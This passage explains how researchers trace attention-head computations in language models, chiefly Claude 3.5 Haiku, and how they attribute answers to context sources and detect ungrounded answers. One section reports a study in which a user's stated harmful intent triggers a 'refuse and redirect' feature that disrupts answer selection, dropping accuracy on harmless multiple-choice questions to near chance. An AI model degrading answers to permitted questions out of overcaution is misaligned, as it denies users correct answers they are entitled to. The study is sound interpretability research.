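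A more serious limitation is that the texts are simple. They follow templates in which each person or object belongs to one group, and no object passes from one person to another. Gur-Arieh and colleagues got similar results when they varied the wording of each group, and Prakash and colleagues report that lookbacks also occur in a separate set of belief stories. But a contract may mention the same company forty times under three names, and a model that tracks "the second party" by its order in a list would need another mechanism to handle that.

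## Tracing features through heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Swapping a whole vector can't show which head used which piece of information. To find out, researchers at Anthropic split a model's vectors into features and trace the features through individual heads. Their main case studies use Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was the company's lightweight production model when Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

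### What frozen attention leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues drew attribution graphs, which trace a model's answer back to features in the prompt. Each node is a feature active at a particular position, and each edge shows how much one feature raises or lowers a later one. The method, from *Circuit Tracing* by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, replaces the model's MLP layers with a transcoder, a second network trained to imitate them using features, only a few of which are active at once.

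The graphs keep the model's original attention heads but freeze each attention weight at the value it had on the prompt. This makes the heads linear, so researchers can divide an effect among the features that contributed to it. However, the graphs don't show how the model computed the attention weights.

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "B" when asked which year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The attribution graph traces this answer to a feature for "B" at the token "B". This shows that the model answered "B" because it attended to that token, but not why it attended there instead of to "A" or "C". Each edge also combines the effects of every head, and every chain of heads, between two features, so the graph doesn't show which heads mattered.

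In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that this gap made the graphs useless for many prompts. They add QK attribution, which explains a head's attention score, and head loadings, which measure how much each head contributes to an edge.

### Splitting a score into pairs of features

An attention score depends on the residual-stream vectors at two positions, x_q and x_k. A sparse autoencoder approximates each vector as a sum of features plus a constant vector b. Whatever it fails to reproduce is an error, e:

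x_q = sum over i of a_i f_i + b + e_q

x_k = sum over j of c_j f_j + b + e_k

Here f_i is the direction of feature i, and a_i and c_i say how active that feature is at the two positions. Substituting these sums into x_qᵀ W_QK x_k and multiplying out gives

score = sum over all pairs (i, j) of a_i c_j (f_iᵀ W_QK f_j) + terms that involve a constant or an error

before the division by √d. Each term in the sum pairs one feature at the current position with one feature at the position being read. Researchers can then list the pairs by size and read their labels.

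Suppose a head at the end of the World War II question reads the position of "1945". The table shows invented contributions to its score.

| At the current position | "Correct answer" at "1945" | "Year" at "1945" |
|---|---|---|
| "Multiple-choice answer needed" | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| Constant | 0.9 | 0 |

The score at "1945" is 5.9. At "1776", the "year" feature is equally active but the "correct answer" feature is not, and the score is 0.2. The head therefore attends to "1945" because of the "correct answer" feature. The constant contributes 0.9, so the head would still tend somewhat to attend to "1945" outside a multiple-choice question.

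The terms add up to the exact score, but how well they explain it depends on the features. If the autoencoder doesn't capture what the head responds to, the largest terms will involve the errors, which have no labels.

To work out what each head carried, Kamath and colleagues consider a source feature s at one position and a target feature t at another, one layer later. The part of the edge that passes through attention is

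sum over heads h of a_s a_t (v_tᵀ O_h V_h v_s) × (weight that head h at t's position gives to s's position)

where a_s and a_t are the activations, v_s and v_t are the directions of the two features, and O_h V_h is the head's output-value matrix. Each head's term in the sum is its head loading.

For example, let the activations be 2 and 3. One head has a middle factor of 0.5 and an attention weight of 0.8, so its loading is 2 × 3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 2.4. Another has a higher attention weight, 0.9, but a middle factor of only 0.1, so its loading is 0.54. Ranking the two heads by attention weight, as in an attention map, would give the wrong order for this edge.

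The formula works only between neighbouring layers, because the number of possible chains of heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. Kamath and colleagues therefore trained an autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge passes through at most one head at a time. As a result, effects through MLP layers are no longer linear as they were with transcoders, and an edge may describe the model's behaviour only for the prompt being studied.

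### Repeating a name and choosing an option

Kamath and colleagues first gave the model a text that mentions Aunt Sally and ends with a second "Aunt". The model predicted "Sally", as an induction head would. The heads that carried "Sally" forward appeared to combine a general preference for names with a preference for names of aunts and uncles.

To test this, the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only from the input to the query-key circuits of roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads. The model stopped predicting "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. The altered heads could still have copied the name, since their output-value circuits received the original vector, but they no longer attended to "Sally". When the researchers also froze the attention weights of the remaining heads, they could get the same effect by altering fewer than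 half as many heads, probably because later heads would otherwise compensate.

One head's score can combine several matches. When the text mentioned "Aunt Mary Sue" and ended with "Aunt Mary", a feature for "Mary" at the current position matched a "token after Mary" feature. The features for names of aunts and uncles also matched each other. The "Mary" feature hardly interacted with the aunt-or-uncle feature, so the two matches contributed separately to the score.

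In the multiple-choice question, the heads that carried "B" forward gave high attention scores to positions with "correct answer" features. As in the invented table, they did this somewhat in any context, and more strongly when features at the current position indicated that the model had to choose an option.

Kamath and colleagues then suppressed the "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B. In two further tests, they added these features to the tokens of option A or option C. They report that the resulting changes in the model's answer support the proposed mechanism. But the tests cover a single question and don't show how the "correct answer" features arise. These features seem to come from a feature for 1945 as the end of the war and from features for "end of World War II" in the question, but error terms hide the steps in between.

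The same method helped explain how the model predicts "grand" (large) to complete a French sentence about the opposite of "petit" (small). Some heads turn features for "small" into features for "large", and they attend to the adjective partly because of "opposite" features at the current position. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "opposite" features, the model instead predicted words close in meaning to "petit", such as "faible".

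### How a stated intention disrupts the choice

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, used the multiple-choice mechanism to study a safety behaviour on a larger set of questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 of their two-option questions correctly. When they preceded each question with a statement suggesting that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%.

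They considered three explanations: the model might no longer represent the right answer as right, a late layer might reverse a correct choice, or something might prevent the answer-selection heads from attending to the right option. The "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option than on the wrong one in about 93% of cases, which counts against the first explanation. But the answer-selection heads no longer reliably attended to the right option, so the problem arose before any late layer could reverse the choice.

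QK attribution pointed to a feature that Goel and colleagues call "refuse and redirect". On ordinary text, it is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. At the current position, this feature interacts negatively with "harm detection" features at the positions being read, which lowers the attention score. In one answer-selection head, the interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random feature pairs. "Refuse and redirect" hardly interacted with the "correct answer" feature.

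Suppressing the "refuse and redirect" feature restored accuracy to 93%. Suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads worked equally well, which is strong evidence that the effect passes through attention. The researchers tested this on the same 129 questions they had used to find the feature, so the test doesn't show how well the result generalises.

The other half of the proposed pair, the "harm detection" feature, is less clear. Suppressing it on the right option did not consistently restore the right answer, though adding it to the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. Harm detection may involve several features across many layers, and the autoencoder's errors also interacted with "refuse and redirect". Goel and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as preliminary.

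An accuracy of 48.1% on questions with two options is close to guessing, while a model that deliberately chose the wrong option would score near zero. The result better fits the researchers' account, in which two opposing effects leave the heads attending about equally to both options. The base model, before assistant training, answered every question correctly.

The statement of harmful intent changed the answers, though the answer-selection heads don't need to attend to it for this to happen. Other parts of the model can write the statement's effects into the vectors at the options and at the end of the prompt. Someone who looked only at these heads' attention maps could therefore miss the statement's influence on the answers.

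### The same question and two sets of heads

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model does this by retrieving "yellow" from what it has learned about bananas and comparing it with the colour in the question.

In both cases, the graph led back to features at "banana". These features differed little between the two prompts, but different heads read them. Kamath and colleagues use the term "concordance heads" for the heads that carried the edge for "yellow", and "discordance heads" for those that carried it for "red". The table shows how pairs of features affected these heads' attention scores at "banana".

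| Colour in the question | Concordance heads | Discordance heads | Feature that the active heads help produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Raises the score | Lowers the score | "Plausible properties of things" |
| Red | Lowers the score | Raises the score | "Discordant statements" |

A concordance head attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and a discordance head attends to it when the colour doesn't. The two heads may read the same content, but they produce different outputs. Whether the model answers "Yes" or "No" therefore depends mainly on which heads attend to "banana". An attention map averaged over all the heads could look much the same for both questions.

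Kamath and colleagues started with the yellow question, suppressed one "yellow" feature in the heads' queries and added one "red" feature. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No", even at moderate intervention strengths. Scaling up the output of a single head of either kind also changed the answer.

Changing "No" to "Yes" with concordance heads took a stronger intervention than changing "Yes" to "No" with discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that this is because a statement must pass several checks to be accepted but can be rejected for failing just one. They compare this to a person who rejects a wrong product of two numbers because it is far too large, without calculating the right one.

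The same heads also seem to check sums. The model says "Yes" when asked whether 18 + 5 = 23, and "No" when 6 replaces 5. Features for numbers at intervals of five were active at "23", and they matched "5" in the concordance heads and "6" in the discordance heads. Again, there was no clear sign that the model first worked out the sum. These examples suggest that the heads check more generally whether two things fit together, but it is unclear how many kinds of properties they can check.

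### Four heads on ordinary text

Studies that choose heads for one task may give a misleading picture of what those heads usually do. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) therefore built a tool, described in *HeadVis*, that shows a head's attention on a broad sample of text, along with QK attributions and similar attributions for the head's output. They used it to examine four heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a dictionary of 10 million features.

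The simplest of the four is an induction head that matches rhymes. In a poem, it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The main query feature at "gleam" represents an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the main key feature represents a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copies the line break. It differs from an ordinary induction head only in its query-key circuit, which matches a sound instead of a token. Luger and colleagues also found heads that match words across languages, opposites, "aunt" with "uncle", and the first items of two lists. Tests that count only repeated tokens miss all of these heads.

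Another head has three unrelated jobs. Earlier research had linked it to measuring the width of a line of text, for which it attends from one line break to a previous one. It also attends between the two parts of a year such as "1776", which the model splits into "1" and "776", and between the pieces of a long word such as "interpretability". Luger and colleagues plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs along the directions in which they varied most, and all three plots showed a separate cluster for each job.

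Knowing the head's functions was not enough to predict exactly when it would perform them. Its attention patterns and feature pairs suggested that it handled every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers put each year into the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986.

The results for the answer-selection head from the multiple-choice study were less clear. None of the examples on which it was most active were multiple-choice questions. They included texts where the model had to classify a sentiment or continue a conversation between two speakers. The head's queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud. In each example Luger and colleagues examined, the head copied content that the model had marked as relevant and was about to mention, but the features that marked it differed between examples.

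The head could be doing one broad job or many narrow ones. The test was to pass the "correct answer" feature through the head's key matrix and look for other features that the matrix maps to a similar direction. The matches were features for other kinds of relevant content, which are nearly at right angles to "correct answer" in the residual stream. The key matrix therefore gives similar directions to several features that are unrelated elsewhere in the model. When the same test was run on a feature for years in the head with three jobs, the only matches were other features for years.

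Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the answer-selection head has one job, but they aren't fully convinced. They examined only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test on other examples. A label such as "relevant content" is also so broad that it's hard to think of an example that would contradict it.

### The odd one out

The fourth head attends to whatever doesn't belong with the current word. Luger and colleagues noticed it attending from "Madrid" to Messi but not to Modrić, who played for Real Madrid. They then wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities and claim that all are in one country, though one is elsewhere. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any other city, compared with about 20% expected by chance.

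This behavior comes from the head's query and key matrices. Luger and colleagues compared vectors for countries and cities by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities had an average similarity of +0.17. After the head's matrices turned countries into queries and cities into keys, the average was −0.47 for a country's own cities and +0.01 for cities elsewhere. The head therefore gives more attention to the foreign city because it lowers the scores of only the country's own cities.

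In ordinary text the pattern was often hard to see. In one passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in a remark about having a real laugh, with a weight of 0.87. QK attribution showed that the largest contribution came from a feature for Ivory Coast at "Ivory" and a feature for Zambia at "a". An earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written the Zambia feature at "a", which is an example of K-composition.

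To test the explanation, Luger and colleagues changed the country. The weight on "a" fell to 0.08 when they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", and to 0.10 with the Zambian capital, Lusaka. With 51 other African countries, the median was 0.27. This fits the idea that the head attends less between things that belong together. But 0.27 is still far below 0.87, so a mismatch with Zambia can't fully explain the strong attention from "Ivory". Something particular to Ivory Coast or its wording probably adds to it.

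The passage is an example of mixing. The information came from the charity's name, which the later head didn't need to attend to. An attention map shows a meaningless link between "Ivory" and "a", and deleting "a" to see whether it mattered would test the wrong word. Luger and colleagues don't claim to fully explain this head either. Some of its examples don't involve places, and others involve places that are all in the same region.

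### Why a single head may be the wrong unit

QK attribution explains scores, but a head's attention weights depend on how the scores at different positions compare. A head that gives A a higher score than B could attend to A when A is present and to B otherwise. Someone looking at one pair of positions at a time would see only that B has a fairly high score. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the scores at all positions, but they have to search by hand for the competing positions that matter.

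A head with several jobs might split neatly into simpler units, because it can write the output of each job in a different direction, which later layers can read separately. An MLP neuron can write in only one direction, so if it has two jobs, later layers need other neurons to tell them apart. Luger and colleagues haven't yet split the head in their example this way.

Splitting heads wouldn't be enough if several heads share one behaviour that none of them shows clearly alone. Researchers call this attention superposition. Jermyn and colleagues reported significant evidence of it in 2025. Besides the experiment that limited each feature to one head, they trained one autoencoder on the value vectors of two layers together. It needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders for the same accuracy, which suggests that some features also extend across layers.

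A year later, Luger and colleagues wrote that they had no confirmed example in a real language model. The two statements are compatible, since a gain in accuracy can suggest sharing without identifying a shared behaviour. The gain could also come simply from duplication among heads that each make sense alone. If five heads all do the same easily described job, a feature restricted to one head would need five copies, while an autoencoder that covers all five heads would need only one.

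Some behaviours may also be hard to describe whichever unit researchers choose. A feature in an MLP layer writes one direction, which researchers can often label with a phrase. A head's score compares two vectors along as many as 64 or 128 directions, and a faithful description might need most of them. Luger and colleagues think two to six directions might be enough for most units, but they don't know. As far as they report, nobody has fully described a unit that needs many directions.

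Jermyn and colleagues tried to reproduce heads' attention patterns from pairs of features, with one direction on the query side and one on the key side. In nearly every version, about 1,000 pairs accounted for almost all of the match, and these pairs were for induction, for example on surnames. Adding more pairs didn't improve the match. Jermyn and colleagues suspect that pairs of single directions can't capture the rest of the patterns.

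### Substitutes for an attention layer

Researchers have tried to replace an attention layer with a larger set of simpler units, as transcoders do for MLP layers. The table compares three such substitutes.

| Substitute | Where it gets attention weights | How its units relate to the original heads |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-output autoencoder | It uses none, because it starts from what the heads have already written | The heads contribute in different proportions on each prompt |
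| Multi-token transcoder | It mixes the original heads' weights | Each unit has a fixed mixture of heads |
| Low-rank sparse attention | It learns new query-key circuits | A unit can cover part of one head or span several |

Attention-output autoencoders are the easiest to train, because they need the vector at only one position at a time. Jermyn and colleagues added them to attribution graphs and found them less helpful than expected, because the new features often resembled ones already in the graph or were easy to guess. The autoencoders also can't show where the information came from.

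Multi-token transcoders show both ends of a transfer, so Jermyn and colleagues generally prefer them. They trained versions with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. One feature attended to surprising items, such as an occasional 2 in a long list of 1s. Features for induction relied mainly on known induction heads. But these transcoders take the original attention weights as given, so they can't explain why a head attended where it did.

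*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) went further by learning new query-key circuits. Its substitute for the attention layer has thousands of heads, but only a few are active at once, and each writes in a single direction. The paper reports cleaner versions of known behaviours, including induction and attention sinks, and a family of heads for particular arithmetic operations in Llama-3.1-8B. The behaviours may look cleaner partly because of the substitute, since newly learned circuits need not match how the original model determines where to attend.

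In all three substitutes, each unit writes in one direction. This can separate the jobs of a single head, like the one that handles years, word pieces and line breaks, because each job has its own directions. It can also bring together a behaviour that several heads share. But it breaks a general copying head into many small features, such as one for each kind of content it copies, even if copying is a single operation in the model. Luger and colleagues suggest trying the substitutes on a few early heads that people already understand, to see whether the units match known jobs.

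### Explaining attention without a substitute

Two methods from 2026 work directly on the model's queries and keys and don't require training another network. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start from a feature that the researcher has chosen. They collect pairs of queries and keys that match on this feature and pairs that don't, keeping other properties the same. For each pair, they multiply every entry of the query by every entry of the key, which gives a table. Then they calculate

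average table for matching pairs − average table for non-matching pairs

Anything unrelated to the feature should cancel out. A standard decomposition of the resulting table gives the few directions in the queries and keys through which the feature affects the score. In an artificial task with a known answer, the method found the right number of directions as long as the head had enough room for all the features. When the head had too little room, it mixed the features, and the method could not separate them.

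Lee and colleagues then applied this to heads in Llama 3.1-8B that pick out items of a requested kind, such as the fruits in a mixed list. Each of five categories took up only one direction. Swapping these five directions between the keys of a fruit and an animal moved attention from one to the other far more than swapping five random directions did. Some attention didn't move, so the heads also use information that the method didn't capture.

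They also looked for two of the mechanisms that Gur-Arieh and colleagues had found by swapping whole vectors. Given a list of which object is in which box, the model can find the right box by the object's place in the list or by the object itself. In nine heads, place usually took up two or three directions, and the object's identity took up nine or ten. Swapping either set moved some of the attention to another box, and swapping both moved most of it.

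This lets researchers split an attention score into a part due to order, a part due to identity and an unexplained remainder. In one example, the order and identity parts favoured different wrong boxes, although the final attention weights barely showed either error. However, the method can find a feature only if someone has thought of it first, so it would not have revealed the Zambia feature at "a" to anyone who wasn't looking for it.

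ACC++, from Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, doesn't require a chosen feature. It also deals with competition between positions, which QK attribution leaves out. It begins with a head that gives a large weight to some position and works backwards:

1. It splits the head's W_QK into pairs of directions and lists what each earlier component wrote along each direction. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
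2. It estimates how much each signal adds to the attention weight after the softmax, so a signal counts only if it raises the chosen position relative to the others.
3. It removes the signals in order of importance until the weight falls below a set threshold, and keeps the removed ones as the explanation.
4. It repeats these steps for the heads that wrote those signals.

The trace requires only one run of the model. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, traces in Gemma-2 2B averaged 215 links, compared with 7,086 for the group's previous method, which used the scores before the softmax.

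Franco and colleagues had a language model label each signal, then checked whether the label fitted texts where the signal was strong better than it fitted random texts. By this test, 63% of signals in GPT-2 small had a usable label, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. Passing this test shows only that a label does better than chance. The largest model had the lowest share, which is a poor sign for larger models, although three models from different families can't establish a trend.

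Some of the labels agree with earlier work. In GPT-2 small, the traces fell into two groups, depending on whether the answer was the first or second name in a pair such as "Jack and Kelly". When the answer was second, four heads marked "Kelly" with a signal labelled "second item in a parallel pair", and a name-mover head then attended to that name. When the answer was first, the same name-mover head relied on more general signals about repeated structure. The study of features at the second "John" had used a different method and found a similar distinction between names before and after "and", which makes it less likely that the distinction is an artefact of either technique.

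ACC++ doesn't explain what led an MLP layer to write a signal, and the threshold is a rule of thumb. A signal can also be necessary for a head's attention without being necessary for the answer. Franco and colleagues tested this by removing some of the signals, which often measurably changed the model's preference for the right name.

### Newer models

Luger and colleagues were still using Claude 3.5 Haiku in May 2026. No published study appears to examine individual heads in a newer production model. Anthropic studied the internals of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in April 2026, but the summary in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a list of the company's interpretability posts, describes work on emotion concepts and doesn't mention heads.

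Outside researchers can do this kind of analysis only on models whose internal vectors they can access. The public version of HeadVis covers every head in Gemma 3 1B, a small open Google model, but only some of the heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In spring 2026, Neuronpedia, an open platform for interpretability tools, announced circuit tracing that includes attention. Luger and colleagues single out heads that attend over long distances as neglected. These include heads that might carry the influence of a system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, through a long conversation.

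## Predicting which earlier text an answer depended on

Tracing features through heads requires access to a model's internals and a lot of expert time, and each trace covers only one prompt. Someone checking an answer usually has a narrower question, such as which sentences of a document the answer depended on. Removing a sentence and scoring the answer again measures this directly. But a long document requires many removals, so researchers have tried to predict the effects of removing each sentence from a small number of removals or from attention weights.

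### Measuring reliance by removal

The context first has to be split into sources, which are usually sentences. For an answer the model has already given, its reliance on a source s is

reliance on s = log p(answer | whole context) − log p(answer | context without s)

The model assigns a probability to each token of the existing answer instead of generating a new one, and the logarithms of these probabilities add up to the answer's log-probability. If removing a sentence lowers the answer's probability from 0.8 to 0.2, its reliance on that sentence is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39 nats. A negative value means the sentence had made the answer less likely.

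When researchers measure which sources a statement in a longer answer depended on, they keep everything the model wrote before that statement, which can hide a source. Suppose the first sentence of an answer copies "21 yards" from a match report and the third sentence repeats it. Without the report, the model can still copy the number from its first sentence, so the third sentence seems not to depend on the report. *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) therefore also counts influence that reaches a token through earlier tokens of the answer.

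An attribution method gives each source a score that should predict the effect of removing it. There are two standard tests of these scores. The top-k drop is how much the answer's log-probability falls when the k highest-scoring sources are removed, so a larger drop means the method found more important sources. The linear datamodeling score tests the scores of all the sources. It is the rank correlation, across many random subsets of the sources, between the sum of the scores in a subset and the actual probability of the answer when the model is given only that subset.

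For example, suppose a method gives three sentences scores of 2, 1 and 0. The table shows four invented removals.

| Sentences kept | Sum of their scores | Actual probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 0.9 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 3 only | 0 | 0.1 |

The scores put the two middle rows in the wrong order, and the rank correlation is 0.8.

Both tests use the effect of removing a passage as the ground truth, so a method can score perfectly and still share any error that removal introduces. Bouke (2026) points out in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* that deleting a passage also shortens the context, moves the later tokens and may break the formatting. These changes can affect the answer's probability regardless of what the passage said. Deleting an irrelevant passage of the same length would give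 a rough estimate of this effect.

### Fitting a simple model to random removals

The obvious method, leave-one-out, removes each source in turn. It needs 98 extra runs for a document of 98 sentences. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, reduced this to a few dozen:

1. Delete a random selection of the sentences, each with a probability of one half, and record the probability of the original statement. Do this 32 times or more.
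2. Convert each probability p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). These have no upper or lower limit, which makes them easier to predict with a sum.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences were present, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero.
4. Use each sentence's weight as its score.

Without the penalty, 32 measurements couldn't determine 98 weights. The penalty works because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a 98-sentence text, and two sentences accounted for most of the effect. Removing both lowered the log-odds by about the sum of their separate effects, as a linear model assumes.

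Sentences that repeat each other break this assumption. Suppose two sentences give the same date, and the log-odds of the answer are 3 if at least one is present and −3 if both are missing. Leave-one-out gives both a score of zero, because either sentence alone keeps the log-odds at 3. Under random removal, the log-odds average 3 when the first sentence is present and 0 when it is absent, since the second is then missing half the time. Each sentence therefore gets a weight of about 3, which correctly marks both as relevant but wrongly predicts that removing just one would lower the log-odds. With five copies of the date, each would get a weight of only about 0.4, which the penalty might reduce to zero, so a fact that a document repeats often can look unimportant.

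Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, on two kinds of question answering and on news summaries. With 32 removals, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, gradients, text similarity, and attention weights averaged over all heads. Averaged attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini.

### Learning how much each head counts

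ContextCite has to start again for every new answer. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead use removals once per model to learn which heads' attention weights are worth trusting. Their method, AT2, gives each head h a coefficient θ_h:

score of a source = sum over heads h of θ_h × (head h's total weight on the source, averaged over the answer's tokens)

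The table shows an invented model with two heads and a context of two sentences.

| | Coefficient | Weight on sentence 1 | Weight on sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Head B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Average of the two heads | | 0.375 | 0.475 |
| AT2 score | | 0.63 | 0.13 |

Averaging ranks sentence 2 first because head B attends to it strongly. In training, however, removing the text that head B attended to made little difference to the answers, so AT2 gives head B a small coefficient and ranks sentence 1 first.

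AT2 starts with equal coefficients for all attention heads, which is the same as averaging their attention, and adjusts them until the scores predict the effects of removing parts of the earlier text. Training uses 2,000 examples with 32 removals each, or 64,000 runs of the model. ContextCite needs at least 32 runs per example, so AT2 takes less compute overall after about 2,000 examples.

Unlike ContextCite, AT2 simulates removal during training by leaving the text in place and blocking every head from reading the removed tokens, so later tokens keep their positions. The language model still has to process gaps that were absent from its own training.

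The tests covered Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on four sets of documents, with 400 examples from each. AT2 predicted the effects of removing text about as well as a method that fits a separate model for each example, using many removals. This was true even on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention again predicted poorly. Coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions worked about as well as those learned on the task itself.

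One test question was about the shortest field goal by Neil Rackers, an American football kicker. A head in layer 19 of Phi-3.5-mini attended to the three distances the answer mentions, while two other heads attended to seemingly unrelated words. AT2 gave high scores to words related to the answer, and averaged attention gave its highest score to what looks like an arbitrary word. The useful heads, those with the largest coefficients, were concentrated in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but spread fairly evenly over the layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

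AT2 scores a new answer in less than half the time of one run of the model, even when it has to recompute attention weights that a fast implementation didn't store. This makes attribution fast enough to use while answering questions. On HotpotQA, Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring passages and had the model answer again, which improved its answers more than choosing passages with 32 removals did.

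The 2019 dispute was about whether attention weights explain outputs at all. AT2 doesn't assume they do, because it counts a head only to the extent that its weights have predicted the effects of removing text. But it uses only attention from the answer's own tokens. In the Dr Quill and Captain Brask example, AT2 could miss the first "Dr" if it scored single words, because the induction head barely attends to it. Scoring whole sentences helps here, since "Dr" and "Quill" are in the same sentence. It doesn't help when the answer's tokens attend to "she" in one sentence and the name it refers to is in the sentence before.

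### Influence is not support

All these methods look for text that influenced an answer. A reader checking a citation usually wants text that supports the answer, meaning that the answer is true according to the text. Text can influence an answer without supporting it, and vice versa.

| | The document supports the statement | The document doesn't support it |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the document makes the statement much less likely | The model read it correctly | The model misread it |
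| Removing the document changes little | The model already knew the fact | The model made the statement up or learned it elsewhere |

If a model is given a report that a drug cut deaths by 12% and writes that deaths rose by 12%, the sentence in the report has a high reliance score even though it contradicts the answer. By contrast, the travel guide's sentence about the Colosseum supports the answer "Rome" but hardly influences it.

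Cohen-Wang and colleagues combined the two ideas. They used ContextCite to find the sentences that most influenced an answer, then asked the same model whether those sentences showed the answer to be correct. On 1,000 questions from each of two datasets, Llama-3-8B distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones better when given only these sentences than when given the whole context.

Bouke tested how well influence alone detects unsupported sentences. The test measures how much each sentence's average token log-probability falls when the entire context is removed, and flags the sentences where it hardly changes. The main dataset, RAGTruth, contains summaries, descriptions of data and answers to questions, in which people marked the unsupported parts. The metric is AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random unsupported sentence above a random supported one, so 0.5 is guessing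 and 1 is perfect.

AUROC was between 0.717 and 0.745 across six scoring models, about as good as trained fact-checking models given one passage at a time. A fact-checker given the whole context did better, as did a language model that judged each sentence, although the language model needed about 47 times as much computation as the test with its smallest scoring model. Adding the influence score to either one didn't help. The score was weakest on short factual questions, where the model can answer from memory and many supported sentences fall into the lower left cell of the table.

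None of the six models had written the answers they scored. The results therefore show whether a sentence is easy to predict without the document, but they don't establish what the model that wrote the sentence relied on.

### Detecting ungrounded answers from attention

A cheaper detector would watch the attention weights while the model writes and raise an alarm when it stops using the document. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, built one from a single number per head, the lookback ratio:

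lookback ratio = C / (C + N)

Here C is the head's average weight per token of the context, and N is its average weight per token of the answer so far. Suppose a head gives 0.6 of its weight to a 300-token article and 0.4 to the 20 tokens written so far. Then C is 0.002, N is 0.02 and the ratio C / (C + N) is about 0.09. When the answer is 200 tokens long, the same split gives a ratio of 0.5. The ratio therefore depends on the length of the answer so far as well as on how the head divides its attention.

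The detector averages each head's ratio over a stretch of text and gives the averages to a simple classifier. Chuang and colleagues trained it on summaries and answers by Llama-2-7B-Chat. The model often made mistakes even though the right facts were in its context, and about half of the summaries contained an error. GPT-4o marked the errors, and people agreed with it on 97% of a sample of 70 summaries. The table compares the detector's AUROC with that of a classifier that uses the model's vectors in layer 28.

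| Detector | Trained on | Marked passages, same task | Marked passages, other task | 8-token windows, same task | 8-token windows, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratios | Questions | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Lookback ratios | Summaries | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Layer 28 vectors | Questions | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| Layer 28 vectors | Summaries | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.59 |

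The columns for marked passages use text that someone has already divided into pieces that are entirely right or entirely wrong. Nobody can do this while a model is writing, so the eight-token windows are the realistic test. On those windows, the lookback ratios transfer to a new task better than the vectors do, but their score of 0.66 is weak for a safety check.

The detector still improved summaries. When Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote eight candidate continuations at a time and the detector chose the best one, the share of correct summaries on a new dataset rose from 49.0% to 58.6%, again as judged by GPT-4o. When the layer 28 classifier chose instead, the share was 48.9%.

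A high ratio doesn't prove that an answer is grounded. The context normally includes the attention sink at the start of the prompt, so a head that attends mostly to the sink can have a high ratio without using the document. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that sinks in the prompt reflect collapsed attention instead of reliable grounding, and that lookback detectors mainly respond to sinks among the generated tokens. A possible improvement, from *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (2026), is to calculate a separate ratio for each retrieved passage and leave out the question and the prompt's fixed opening.

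The usefulness of attention signals also varies a lot between models. In *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026), scores for how concentrated attention was on the source detected errors in clinical summaries with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.77 for a model trained on medical data. For the general model Qwen3-8B, only one way of combining the scores did meaningfully better than guessing.

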